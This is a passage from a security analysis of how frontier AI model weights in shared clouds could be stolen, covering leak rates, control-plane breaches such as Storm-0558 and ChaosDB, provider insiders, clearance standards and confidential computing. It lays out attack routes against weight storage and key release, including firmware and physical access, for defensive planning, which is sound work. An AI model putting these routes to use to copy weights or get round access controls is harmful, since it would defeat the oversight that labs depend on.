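| L1TF Reloaded, 1 byte per second | 32 seconds | about 32,000 years | about 177,000 years |
| VMScape, 32 bytes per second | 1 second | about 990 years | about 5,500 years |
| GPUBreach, under 5 gigabytes per second | well under a second | at least 3 minutes | at least 19 minutes |

Finding the key takes much longer than reading it. VMScape could read 32 bytes in a second but needed about 18 minutes to extract a disk key. In the L1TF Reloaded runs, reading the web server's key, which is longer than 32 bytes, took only 0.4 of the 14.2 hours. An attacker can still get a key within a day, while extracting the weights would take 990 years.

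An attacker could run 10,000 virtual machines in parallel, each beside a machine that holds the weights. If each read a different part at 32 bytes per second, together they would read one terabyte in about 36 days. A state could afford the rent, but it would have to get a virtual machine placed beside the lab's machines thousands of times. The weights would also have to stay in the host's memory, but they normally only pass through it on the way to the accelerators. Slow processor leaks are therefore a poor way to steal weights directly. This conclusion does not extend to shared GPUs, where GPUBreach shows that a single flaw can expose data at full memory speed.

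An attacker who steals the key that encrypts a checkpoint still needs the encrypted files to get the weights. A well-run key-management service also keeps its master keys inside special hardware, out of reach of leaks from ordinary memory. A login credential with permission to read the weights is more valuable to an attacker because it bypasses the encryption. An attacker who has one could download the files in little more than an hour, unless an alarm or an output cap stopped the download.

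Labs can make stolen credentials less useful by having them expire quickly. A credential that lasts an hour would expire before a 14-hour attack finished, but might still be valid after an 18-minute one. Expiry helps less once the attacker has mapped the target's memory, because the mapping takes most of the time. Binding a credential to particular machines protects more strongly, because the attacker then has to use it from inside the lab's own systems.

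### What whole-machine rental removes and what it leaves

A frontier lab that rents whole machines for its accelerators doesn't share them with other customers. Those customers therefore can't use the attacks above to spy on the lab, since the attacks all require the attacker's code to run on the same machine. AWS sells this arrangement as Dedicated Hosts. It also offers "bare metal" machines that run without a hypervisor, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020).

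AWS and Google told Hertogh and colleagues that their dedicated and shared hosts differ only in which virtual machines the provider places on them. Keeping other customers off a dedicated host therefore depends on the provider's control plane placing virtual machines correctly.

Renting whole machines also doesn't keep out hostile code that reaches the lab's machines another way. A lab may run programs for its users or for AI agents that use tools, and an intruder may have taken over an employee's account. GPUThor demonstrates the takeover of a host from an ordinary program on a card with a single tenant. Once a hostile program is inside the cluster, the boundary between containers matters as much as it would in a shared cloud.

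An attacker can sometimes work over the network from a different machine. Lin and colleagues mention earlier Rowhammer attacks through RDMA, which lets one computer access another's memory directly over a fast network. Many AI clusters use RDMA. If the lab has the accelerators' network to itself, other customers can't reach it, but the links to storage and the rest of the cloud are still shared.

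Renting whole machines for computing does not protect checkpoints kept in the provider's ordinary storage service, where only encryption and access rules separate them from other customers' files.

A machine in a shared cloud may still hold data from the customer who used it before. Lin and colleagues report that other researchers have recovered web pages and the outputs of AI models from data left in GPU memory. The provider therefore has to erase memory and local drives between customers, which protects a lab that gives a machine back.

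Firmware, the low-level software inside drives, network cards and management controllers, is harder to clean because malicious changes to it could survive the installation of a new operating system. Bare-metal customers have direct access to the processor and memory, so the provider needs to keep them away from the firmware or check and restore it after each tenancy. In the Nitro system, the management controller connects to the Nitro cards over a private link, separate from the main board that runs customers' work. Physical changes can persist too. GPUThor showed that an attacker could use up a GPU's spare memory rows, after which errors in that part of the memory continued through resets and reboots.

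A cluster needs many modest computers around it to assign jobs, collect logs, build software and let staff log in. Some of these computers hold credentials that can fetch the weights, so running them on cheap shared virtual machines is risky even though none of them holds the weights. A credential is small enough that a leak of 32 bytes per second can expose it. If a lab rents thousands of whole machines but keeps such a credential on a shared virtual machine, attackers can target the credential instead, which is easier.

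Fixing this costs little compared with the accelerators. The lab can put every machine that holds a powerful credential on a dedicated host, in line with RAND's SL3 list. A lab that can't do this immediately can avoid burstable instance types and choose instances large enough not to share a cache. AWS says half of the largest size is enough on a typical two-processor Intel system. The lab can't make these choices for the machines that run the provider's own storage, identity and key services, which it does not rent and can't inspect.

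## The shared control plane

Even a lab that rents whole machines manages them through the control plane, software it shares with the cloud's other customers. The control plane routinely copies and moves customers' data, so an attacker who can send it commands doesn't need a flaw in a processor or hypervisor to copy that data.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a lab wants to copy a storage volume (a kind of virtual disk) that holds a checkpoint. The engineer's software sends a signed request to an address that many customers use. The details differ between providers, but the request typically goes through five steps.

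| Step | What happens | What customers share | What is the lab's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The identity service verifies the signature and works out which account sent the request | The service and, with some providers, the keys that sign its tokens | Its users' credentials |
| Authorization | Software compares the request with the rules on who may copy what | The software that applies the rules | The rules |
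| Orchestration | The storage service finds the volume, reserves space and starts the copy | The scheduler, its records and its internal credentials | The data on the volume |
| Key service | The service unlocks the key that encrypts the volume | The service and the hardware under it | The master key and the rules for its use |
| Host agent | A program on the machine that will use the copy, or on a card attached to it, receives the key and connects the volume | The agent's software and the channel that sends it orders | The machine, if the lab rents all of it |

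The lab mostly supplies rules and keys, and relies on shared software to apply them. If the identity check accepts a forged request, later steps treat it as the lab's own.

The copy moves between the provider's storage servers and never passes through the lab's machines, so an output cap on the lab's cluster wouldn't slow it down. The attacker could then connect the copy to a machine in another account, provided the key service unlocks it there.

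Renting whole machines changes only the last row of the table, and even there the control plane determines what the machines load when they start. At a dedicated site, walls and guards keep strangers away from the hardware, but the provider's shared systems control the machines over the network. Removing this dependence requires a cluster with its own control plane.

### The stolen signing key

When a user logs in, the identity service usually issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. Other services accept any token with a valid signature. Someone who steals the signing key can therefore create tokens for any user without knowing that user's password.

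In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, used a Microsoft key to break into email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

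Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for old keys that still worked. Microsoft had also begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, without properly updating the software meant to distinguish them. As a result, the consumer key could be used to open essentially any business mailbox on the service.

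The State Department noticed unusual activity in its mail systems on June 15. The next day it saw several alerts from a rule it had built on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium license. Between June 24 and July 3, Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys. It investigated 46 theories of the theft, but by the end of the Board's review the company still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

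The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It found that other large providers had protections Microsoft lacked, so the case partly reflects Microsoft's practices rather than a weakness of every shared cloud. The group stole email, and the Board did not report that it used the key to reach stored files as large as a model's weights.

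The case shows that a state-linked group is interested in this layer and can break into it. Storm-0558 had already searched Microsoft's internal documents in 2021 for material on Azure management and identity. The Board also reports that industry investigators link the group to the 2009 attack on Google and the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA.

### Two master keys in one database service

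Researchers at Wiz have twice gained access to other customers' data in Cosmos DB, a database service on Azure. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes the first case, from August 2021, which went through several of the steps in the table:

1. Cosmos DB let customers run their own code in a container, and by mistake it ran code in one programming language with full administrative rights.
2. The firewall rules that kept the container away from internal addresses were inside the container, so the researchers deleted them.
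3. They queried the service that sends settings to the host agent, and received 25 certificates with the matching private keys.
4. One certificate let them log in to the orchestration system, which listed more than 500 database instances. Another decrypted those databases' access keys.

The login certificate also worked over the internet on orchestration systems in other regions. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected several thousand customers. It disabled the feature within two days of Wiz's report and told customers it had no indication that anyone except the researchers had obtained their keys, according to Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers*. To complete the repair, customers had to replace their access keys, which Microsoft couldn't do for them. BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability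 you can imagine'* adds that the flaw may have existed since 2019.

The second case became public in July 2026. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains how a specially written database query let the researchers run code on a gateway that handles many customers' queries. From there they reached a signing key that could fetch the access key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. Accounts with no public network access were exposed too, because the gateway enforced that restriction. Microsoft's own services, including its identity service, store data in Cosmos DB.

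Microsoft blocked the entry point two days after Wiz reported it in November 2025. It did not finish removing the master key until July 2026, when it finished introducing a new credential system in all regions, according to InfoQ (2026). Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorized activity apart from the researchers' tests.

Wiz did not report general access to the storage services where a lab would normally keep checkpoints in either case. The ChaosDB researchers obtained keys to some Azure storage accounts, but these held Cosmos DB's own logs and customers' saved notebooks. But four years after ChaosDB, a machine that ran customers' queries could still reach a secret that gave control over every account. Wiz recommends a small, heavily audited boundary around anything a customer can run, with powerful credentials kept outside it.

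### Tokens that worked for any customer

A flaw in Entra ID, which organizations use to manage identities in Microsoft's cloud, was more directly relevant to weights. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes internal tokens that Microsoft's services used to act on behalf of users. The tokens lasted 24 hours, couldn't be revoked in that time and bypassed customers' access policies. An older programming interface also failed to check which customer a token came from.

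Mollema, a security researcher, could therefore request a token in a test account and use it to impersonate an administrator at another organization. An attacker needed two identifiers. One was public, and Mollema estimated that guessing the other would take minutes to hours.

A top administrator in Entra ID can take control of the organization's resources in Azure, so an attacker could have used the flaw to reach weights that a lab stored there. The victim's logs would not have shown the attacker reading the directory. They usually recorded changes to permissions, but under the name of a real administrator.

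Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after Mollema reported it in July 2025, and restricted the tokens further in August. Its internal monitoring detected no abuse, which is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't check this well because Microsoft kept no logs of issuing the tokens. According to Practical 365, the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 and had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security program Microsoft announced in 2023.

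### Cases at other companies

Google's cloud has had similar problems, including two that the security company Tenable reported in 2026. In *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy*, the weakness was a service account with broad permission to read customers' storage. An attacker could replace a data table with a pointer to another customer's files, and the service would then fetch them. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes a flaw in a tool for AI developers that exposed users' login credentials after minimal interaction by the victim.

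The number of published cases is not a reliable basis for ranking the providers. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that providers don't always disclose flaws that require no action from customers, and researchers don't examine every cloud equally closely.

Attackers have recently had more success against smaller companies. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists at least nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October. Read and McCarthy later added NVIDIA's Brev, where intruders may have obtained keys for logging in to customers' virtual machines. These attackers mostly seem to have wanted free use of AI models. Still, a lab that rents extra capacity from a smaller supplier also depends on that supplier's control plane, which may be less well defended than a hyperscaler's.

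### Controllers below the operating system

The provider can also manage servers through a separate network that connects to their baseboard management controllers, which let staff restart servers remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that each controller works independently of the server's operating system and can also change startup settings and install new firmware.

An attacker who takes over a controller can change what the server loads at startup. When the server rejoins the cluster, it fetches the weights with its own valid credentials, and the attacker's code can read them as they arrive. The attacker may have to wait until then to get the weights, since a restart normally clears the server's memory. Replacing the hard drive may not remove a change made in the firmware.

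Guo and Tomlinson list the known kinds of weakness in these controllers: side channels that leak credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, memory errors, and flaws that let an attacker move from the controller to the server. The draft doesn't estimate how common these weaknesses are in working AI clusters, and there is little public evidence about it.

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a recent demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium of tampering rather than theft. It showed how an attack on the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells firmware security, so independent tests would be more convincing.

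The weights could also leave through the management network, as the think tank IAPS notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for management ports, copying 5.6 terabytes takes about 12 hours. An output cap therefore has to cover this network as well as the main one.

Even when customers rent whole machines, the controllers stay connected to the provider's management systems. AWS connects the controller to the Nitro cards by a private link, which makes it harder for a customer to attack the controller from the server. This design gives less protection against someone who has already taken over the systems that manage the cards.

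### The providers' case

Cloud providers answer that they have strong internal controls, fix flaws quickly and can watch for attacks across many customers. There is evidence for all three claims.

Some providers have designed their identity systems to limit what a stolen key can do. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google rebuilt its system after the 2009 attack and now records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. AWS signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys. The Board recommends that every provider adopt measures like these and replace keys automatically and often.

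Separate keys for each customer prevent one stolen key from exposing every customer. They help less against an attacker who wants one particular lab's weights, because that lab's key is enough. The attacker still has to find and steal the right key, and can't get in with one taken from a neglected consumer system.

Providers also repair their shared systems for all customers at once. Microsoft blocked access through each of the three flaws within about three days of researchers reporting it, and only ChaosDB required customers to act. Conference Intel's *When One Vulnerability Cascades Across Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a talk by two AWS employees on how AWS coordinates urgent repairs when a flaw in outside software affects many of its services. A lab running its own control plane would have to do this work with a much smaller staff.

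Monitoring has a more mixed record. After the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft searched its whole service and identified 21 other affected organizations, which no single customer could have done. But Microsoft had missed the intrusion until then, and it lacked the logs to determine how the key was stolen.

These strengths should stop most criminals and some state operations. They protect less well against an OC5 attacker who exploits flaws the provider hasn't discovered and so can't patch. A provider that takes two days to block an intruder will also be too late if the weights can be copied in an afternoon.

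### What a lab can add

A lab can keep its checkpoints in a separate cloud account that few employees can use. This is cheap and limits the damage from a stolen employee password. But it relies on the provider to keep accounts apart, and that separation failed in the Entra ID and Cosmos DB cases. Mollema found that no customer setting would have blocked the Entra ID attack.

Using another region of the same cloud may not help either, since one key or certificate worked across regions in both Cosmos DB cases. Some providers also run more strongly separated partitions, such as national clouds for governments. Microsoft's national clouds have their own signing keys, so Mollema thought the attack was unlikely to cross into them from the public cloud, but couldn't test this. Mollema also expected that customers inside the same national cloud could still have attacked each other. A lab in a partition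 still shares a control plane, though with fewer customers.

Requiring several people to approve dangerous actions, such as exporting a checkpoint or changing the rules for a key, protects against one dishonest or deceived employee. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions in AI data centers. But if the provider's software enforces the approval requirement, an attacker who controls that software may be able to forge the approvals or skip the check. The lab can avoid this by running the approval system on its own hardware.

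Encryption keys can offer the strongest protection, depending on who holds them. With a customer-managed key, the lab sets the rules for using the key, but the key stays inside the provider's key service. With an external key manager, the master key stays on hardware that the lab controls outside the cloud, and the provider's service must send that hardware a request to unlock the data. The lab then has its own log of requests and can block all of them at once. However, a fault in the lab's hardware can prevent machines from starting.

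An external key manager has trouble recognizing a false request because the provider's control plane both delivers the request and supplies the information about who is asking and why. An attacker inside the control plane could make a theft look like a routine restart.

A lab can avoid the provider's key service by encrypting the weights before uploading them. An attacker who copies the storage volume then gets only unreadable data, even with full control of the provider's storage, identity and key services. This is a very good defense for an old checkpoint that no machine is using, provided the lab keeps the key out of the cloud.

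Encryption doesn't work as well for the copies of the weights that serve customers. An ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so the lab has to release the key to that machine. The provider's control plane starts the machine and can influence what it runs. If an attacker uses the control plane to load altered software, the lab may send the key to the attacker.

Key releases are also too frequent for people to approve one by one. If a lab serves a model on 5,000 machines and each restarts twice a month, its key manager handles about 330 releases a day. One extra request could easily go unnoticed. Once the machine that made it has decrypted the weights, revoking the key doesn't recover them.

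The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping keys in isolated systems and releasing them as little as possible. A lab can apply the same principle by sending keys only to a few approved machines, each for a short time. The lab needs attestation from the chips themselves to verify the machines' software without trusting the control plane.

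## Access by the provider's staff and to its buildings

A provider's staff build, run and repair the systems that isolate customers from each other. An employee bribed or threatened by a state may already have the access an outside attacker would have to steal.

### Who could reach the weights

Providers divide the work differently, so the table shows typical roles and the usual limits on them at a well-run company.

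| Role | What the access allows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who ship host software | Adding code that runs beneath the customer's own software, on every machine that installs the update | Review by a second engineer, signed updates, gradual release |
| Support staff | Seeing settings, logs and files that customers send; with some providers, temporary access to customer data | Customer approval, time limits, logging |
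| Key-service operators | Changing the software that decides who may use a key | Hardware with no function for exporting master keys, approval by several people |
| Technicians who replace parts | Touching running machines, removing parts, plugging in devices | Encrypted drives, cameras, work orders, searches at the door |
| Guards | Letting people in, ignoring what the cameras show | No account on the machines, electronic entry records |
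| Contractors for power, cooling, cleaning and building work | Being near the machines, sometimes for days | Escorts, locked areas |
| Managers and executives | Ordering or pressuring any of the others, changing the rules | Internal audits, criminal law, the need to involve other people |

A technician can reach the machines in one building, while an engineer who ships host software can remotely reach machines in every region. But the engineer leaves a record in the code and has to get the change past a reviewer. These limits depend on the roles checking one another, so a guard and a technician who work together are more dangerous than either alone.

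### The claim that operators have no access

On many systems, administrators who log in to a machine to repair it could also look at a customer's data. AWS says that no person or system can log in to its Nitro hosts, access the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read the data on encrypted storage volumes. Staff can maintain a host only through a limited set of commands, which AWS authenticates and logs. None of these commands gives access to customer data.

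This is much stronger than a rule against looking, because a bribed administrator can break a rule but would have to find a flaw or change the software to get around a missing function.

The main outside evidence is NCC Group's architecture review of the Nitro design, which AWS commissioned in late 2022 and which focused on specific claims about Nitro's programming interfaces (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). AWS quotes NCC Group as finding no gaps that would undermine those claims "as a matter of design". NCC Group affirmed that the provider's employees can't log in to the host or read customer content on local storage or encrypted volumes, and that no administrative interface can access customer content on the host.

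The words "as a matter of design" matter because an architecture review can establish that a design contains no route to customer memory, but not that every machine matches the design or that the design has stayed the same since 2023. "L1TF Reloaded" supplied some evidence from working machines, where it found no other tenant's memory within reach of AWS's hypervisor.

AWS's engineers also keep updating the software, and a malicious update could add the missing function, so the claim depends on how well AWS reviews and signs its code. The claim also covers only the hosts. An employee who could make the control plane accept a false request in the lab's name might copy a storage volume without logging in to a host.

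The best-known equivalents at Google and Microsoft, Access Approval and Customer Lockbox, let customers approve or refuse requests by the provider's staff to see their data, with exceptions for some emergencies and legal demands. These products make access visible, but staff can still get it if someone approves. Both companies also sell confidential computing, which is meant to create a technical barrier to access.

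### What someone in the building can do

AWS's statement concerns logins and administrative commands. It doesn't discuss a person who opens the machine.

In late 2025, commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this in response to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework.) One commenter held that a competently built cloud doesn't let anyone bypass its access controls, even from inside the data hall, and cited Nitro and the NCC Group review. Someone replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of successful attacks, and thought a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights from a typical rack that was running them. They added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centers would need to withstand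 physical attacks, which suggested that current ones fall short.

For ordinary machines, the reply is more convincing, because the weights are decrypted in memory while the model runs. RAND's examples of physical attacks include the "cold boot" method, published in 2008. Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power, and for longer if cold, so an attacker can cut the power and read out encryption keys. High-bandwidth memory is harder to attack this way because it is in the same package as the accelerator. But the host's ordinary memory is often on removable modules, and the weights or the keys to them pass through it when a machine starts up. An attacker could also connect a device to the machine's internal ports or its management controller.

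The attacker needs an excuse to touch the machine, and repairs are a common one because parts fail constantly in a large cluster. The attacker must also carry the data out, but a pocket-sized drive can hold 5.6 terabytes. A cap on network output doesn't prevent this, so searches at the exit are as important as checks at the entrance.

Stealing a server would achieve much less, because its memory loses its contents soon after the server is unplugged and its encrypted drives are unreadable without the keys. RAND cites a 2007 news report about masked thieves who raided a shared data center in Chicago that had been raided before.

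### Whether a hyperscaler could staff one site to the top standard

Under a strict reading, RAND's SL4 rule against third-party access keeps all of the provider's employees away from machines that hold the weights. Under a looser one, the provider's technicians may repair the machines as long as they can't read the weights. A no-access design could then meet the requirement if it also withstood physical attacks. RAND combines the rule with an advanced insider-threat program, practice break-ins and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

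The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires every system with a network path to protected information to be in a physically hardened area called a Red Zone. It defines five levels of private clearance, SenL-1 to SenL-5. SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 holders and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site logs everything they do. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one SenL-5 holder, must also approve operations on the weights.

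One site would need a manageable number of cleared staff. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so filling one post around the clock takes about five people and keeping a pair on duty takes about ten. If a site has 100,000 accelerators, 5% of them need hands-on repair each year, and each repair takes a pair two hours, repairs would take about 27 hours a day. That is more than one pair can cover, so the site would need two pairs on duty at all times, or about 20 cleared technicians. Guards, electricians and cooling engineers would also need clearances or escorts, so the total might be 100 or more.

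A hyperscaler can find that many people. AWS already runs separate clouds for classified government work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude models for national security customers that run in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user of those clouds needs at least a Secret clearance and has to work from an accredited network.

The same rules would be much harder to apply in a shared region. Technicians repairing other customers' machines in the same hall would need clearances or escorts. Remote work is a bigger obstacle, because the draft requires people to be inside a Red Zone whenever they access the protected network. Provider engineers could no longer diagnose faults from their ordinary offices, and the site would have to check their software before running it. A hyperscaler could therefore staff a dedicated site, but it could not manage that site the way it manages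 the rest of its cloud.

The draft also has a chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. At a rented site, the lab and the provider would have to agree on which of them employs that officer. If the provider does, the officer would be accrediting their employer's building.

### Whether private vetting is enough

In the draft, higher clearance levels require deeper vetting. SenL-1 requires baseline checks, while the top two levels require interviews with the candidate and references. Monitoring also increases, from periodic criminal checks and account audits to intensive tracking of how SenL-5 holders use the most restricted systems. SenL-5 holders also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job.

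Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances. They leave open whether it is enough for SL5 or whether governments need to help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with foreign agents. Governments can also restrict who does the work, as the US Defense Department has done by barring cloud providers from using staff in China on its systems.

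Government clearances don't reliably keep out spies either. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US military intelligence, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI. Both had high clearances and went undetected for many years. RAND also cites a report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families, and vetting can't catch such coercion if it begins after a person is hired.

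The two-person rule is meant to compensate for this weakness. It is very effective for a small group but much less so for a large one. Suppose that each cleared person has a 1 in 200 chance of secretly working for a foreign state, independently of the others. Among 20 people, the chance of at least one such person is about 10%, and the chance of at least two is about 0.5%. Among 2,000 people there would be about ten, and two of them might well end up on the same shift.

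A state that targets one site would try to recruit a second person, so the cases wouldn't be independent. Changing the pairs often, as NIST suggests for two-person approvals, makes this harder because the two recruits have to be on duty together.

Labs that rent from many suppliers have to rely on many vetting programs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second risk report, notes Anthropic's warning that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed. The post also describes the Mythos Preview incident in April, when contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key that worked for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, and the companies were not cloud hosts, but the case shows how a lab can be exposed through workers it didn't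 hire.

### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

Habryka's post was mainly about what Anthropic had promised. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights of models under its ASL-3 security standard. The attackers it covered included corporate espionage teams but not sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

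Habryka argued in four steps:

1. The promise covers espionage teams at any company, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. All three companies offer Claude in many regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access. It could alter entry logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
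4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. He declined to discuss particular partners. He later answered Habryka's concerns by saying that sophisticated insiders are excluded from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop.

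Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He thought it natural to count people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorized access. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He said his main concern at current capability levels was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. He later clarified that he considered partner employees within the policy's scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights.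 His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners.

They also disagreed about motive. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that at least one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and compared the theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that it would be a felony and that getting caught would harm Microsoft far more than the theft could benefit it.

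Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic justified the exclusion in its changelog partly by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model, a description that fits its own staff better than the workforces of three cloud companies. His conclusion that Anthropic broke its promise is less certain. It depends on how easily weights can be extracted from the machines Anthropic uses, and neither side published evidence about those machines.

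Habryka proposed making an explicit exception for major cloud providers, using a word other than "insider", or at least defining the term. Anthropic does none of these in its current documents. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, it says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but doesn't mention cloud providers' staff. In its February risk report, it still includes corporate espionage among the threats it covers and excludes insiders with access to systems that process the weights, without specifying whose employees count as insiders.

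Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that can dramatically speed up AI research, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone. Even without an executive's support, a state can recruit or threaten a technician, and Anthropic explicitly treats state programs that target it by compromising insiders as out of scope.

### What a lab can verify

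Most of the safeguards Anthropic has published guard against its own employees and people who steal their credentials. The February report lists ten, including a second employee's approval for access to weights, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts and limits on outgoing data. The cloud provider's own policy tools enforce the rule against storing weights in unapproved places. A lab needs other evidence to find out what the provider's staff are doing.

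Audit reports are the easiest evidence to get. An auditor examines the provider's controls, often by checking samples over a set period, and many customers use the same report. The report is good evidence that the provider has a working system of background checks and entry records, but weak evidence about a particular rack on a particular night. Another weakness is that the provider usually pays the auditor.

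If the contract grants inspection rights, a lab can have inspectors check doors, cameras and seals, and compare the machines in a rack with the lab's inventory. But announced visits give the provider time to prepare, and a lab whose weights are in dozens of buildings can inspect each one only occasionally.

Logs and camera feeds cover the time between visits, but the provider produces them. Habryka, who was guessing at Anthropic's contracts from outside the company, doubted that it had access to cameras or tamper-proof entry logs for the machines that run Claude. He added that even with access, Anthropic could do little to confirm that the cameras covered the right machines or that the servers were where the provider said they were. Any evidence that passes through the provider's systems has this problem. A lab can reduce it by installing its own cameras and door sensors and sending the recordings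 straight to its own staff.

A locked cage with the lab's own guards gives the strongest control over physical access. The lab can require a work order and an escort for every technician, search technicians as they leave, and keep its own record of each repair. This is practical at a dedicated site, or in a separate room if the provider agrees, but not for machines that the provider spreads through ordinary halls and reassigns between customers. A cage also doesn't stop engineers from sending software to the machines remotely.

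A lab can also plant fake model weights as a trap. Anthropic (2026) includes them among the planned safeguards it first described in 2024. Nobody has a legitimate reason to copy these files, so any attempt is a clear warning. To catch a provider's employee, the alarm has to reach the lab by a route the employee can't switch off.

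## Protecting weights in use with confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to prevent the cloud provider from reading the weights. It runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware protects from the provider's administrators and from the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor. If the provider can't read the weights, it matters much less who else uses its cloud or who works there, which makes confidential computing the strongest technical argument for keeping weights in a shared cloud.

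Ideally, a lab would never decrypt the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it can't yet handle AI models at the necessary scale and speed. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere for use, and a TEE limits where that can happen.

### From encrypted file to model output

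Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a lab could serve a model on machines it doesn't control. They assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the machine and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Their design has five steps:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and uploads them to the provider's storage.
2. A program on the host machine starts the TEE and loads a small program into it that can run a model. The small program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
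3. The hardware computes fingerprints of the software in the TEE and signs a statement that lists them. This is the attestation. It also contains a new public key, whose private counterpart stays in the TEE.
4. The lab's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it back. The host passes the message along but can't open it.
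5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model. Only the model's output leaves.

Attestation lets the key service detect a false request without relying on the provider's control plane. The request carries a signature from the chip, and altered software produces the wrong fingerprints.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If a lab finds a flaw in an old version of the program but forgets to remove that version from the approved list, an attacker can start it, let it receive the key and then exploit the flaw. An attacker may also get the weights if the key service accepts a TEE in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect the program as it runs.

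The location of the key service matters as much as the TEE. The provider's own service is the most convenient choice and may have built-in support for checking attestations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account could edit the rules for releasing keys and decrypt the weights elsewhere. The provider could do the same, since it runs the service. A lab that doesn't want to trust its provider therefore has to run the key service itself.

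The weights also have to get from the main processor to the accelerators. In NVIDIA's current products, the processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so a flaw in either chip's TEE can expose them. The accelerator could instead do all the decryption, with the processor passing on data it can't read.

### Which accelerators have a TEE

NVIDIA has built trusted execution environments into its server GPUs since the Hopper generation. Its newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the platform encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. One protected rack can therefore hold a complete copy of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

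NVIDIA's Vera Rubin is now in production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. AWS and Google are not on the list, although Google announced confidential machines with Hopper GPUs in May 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

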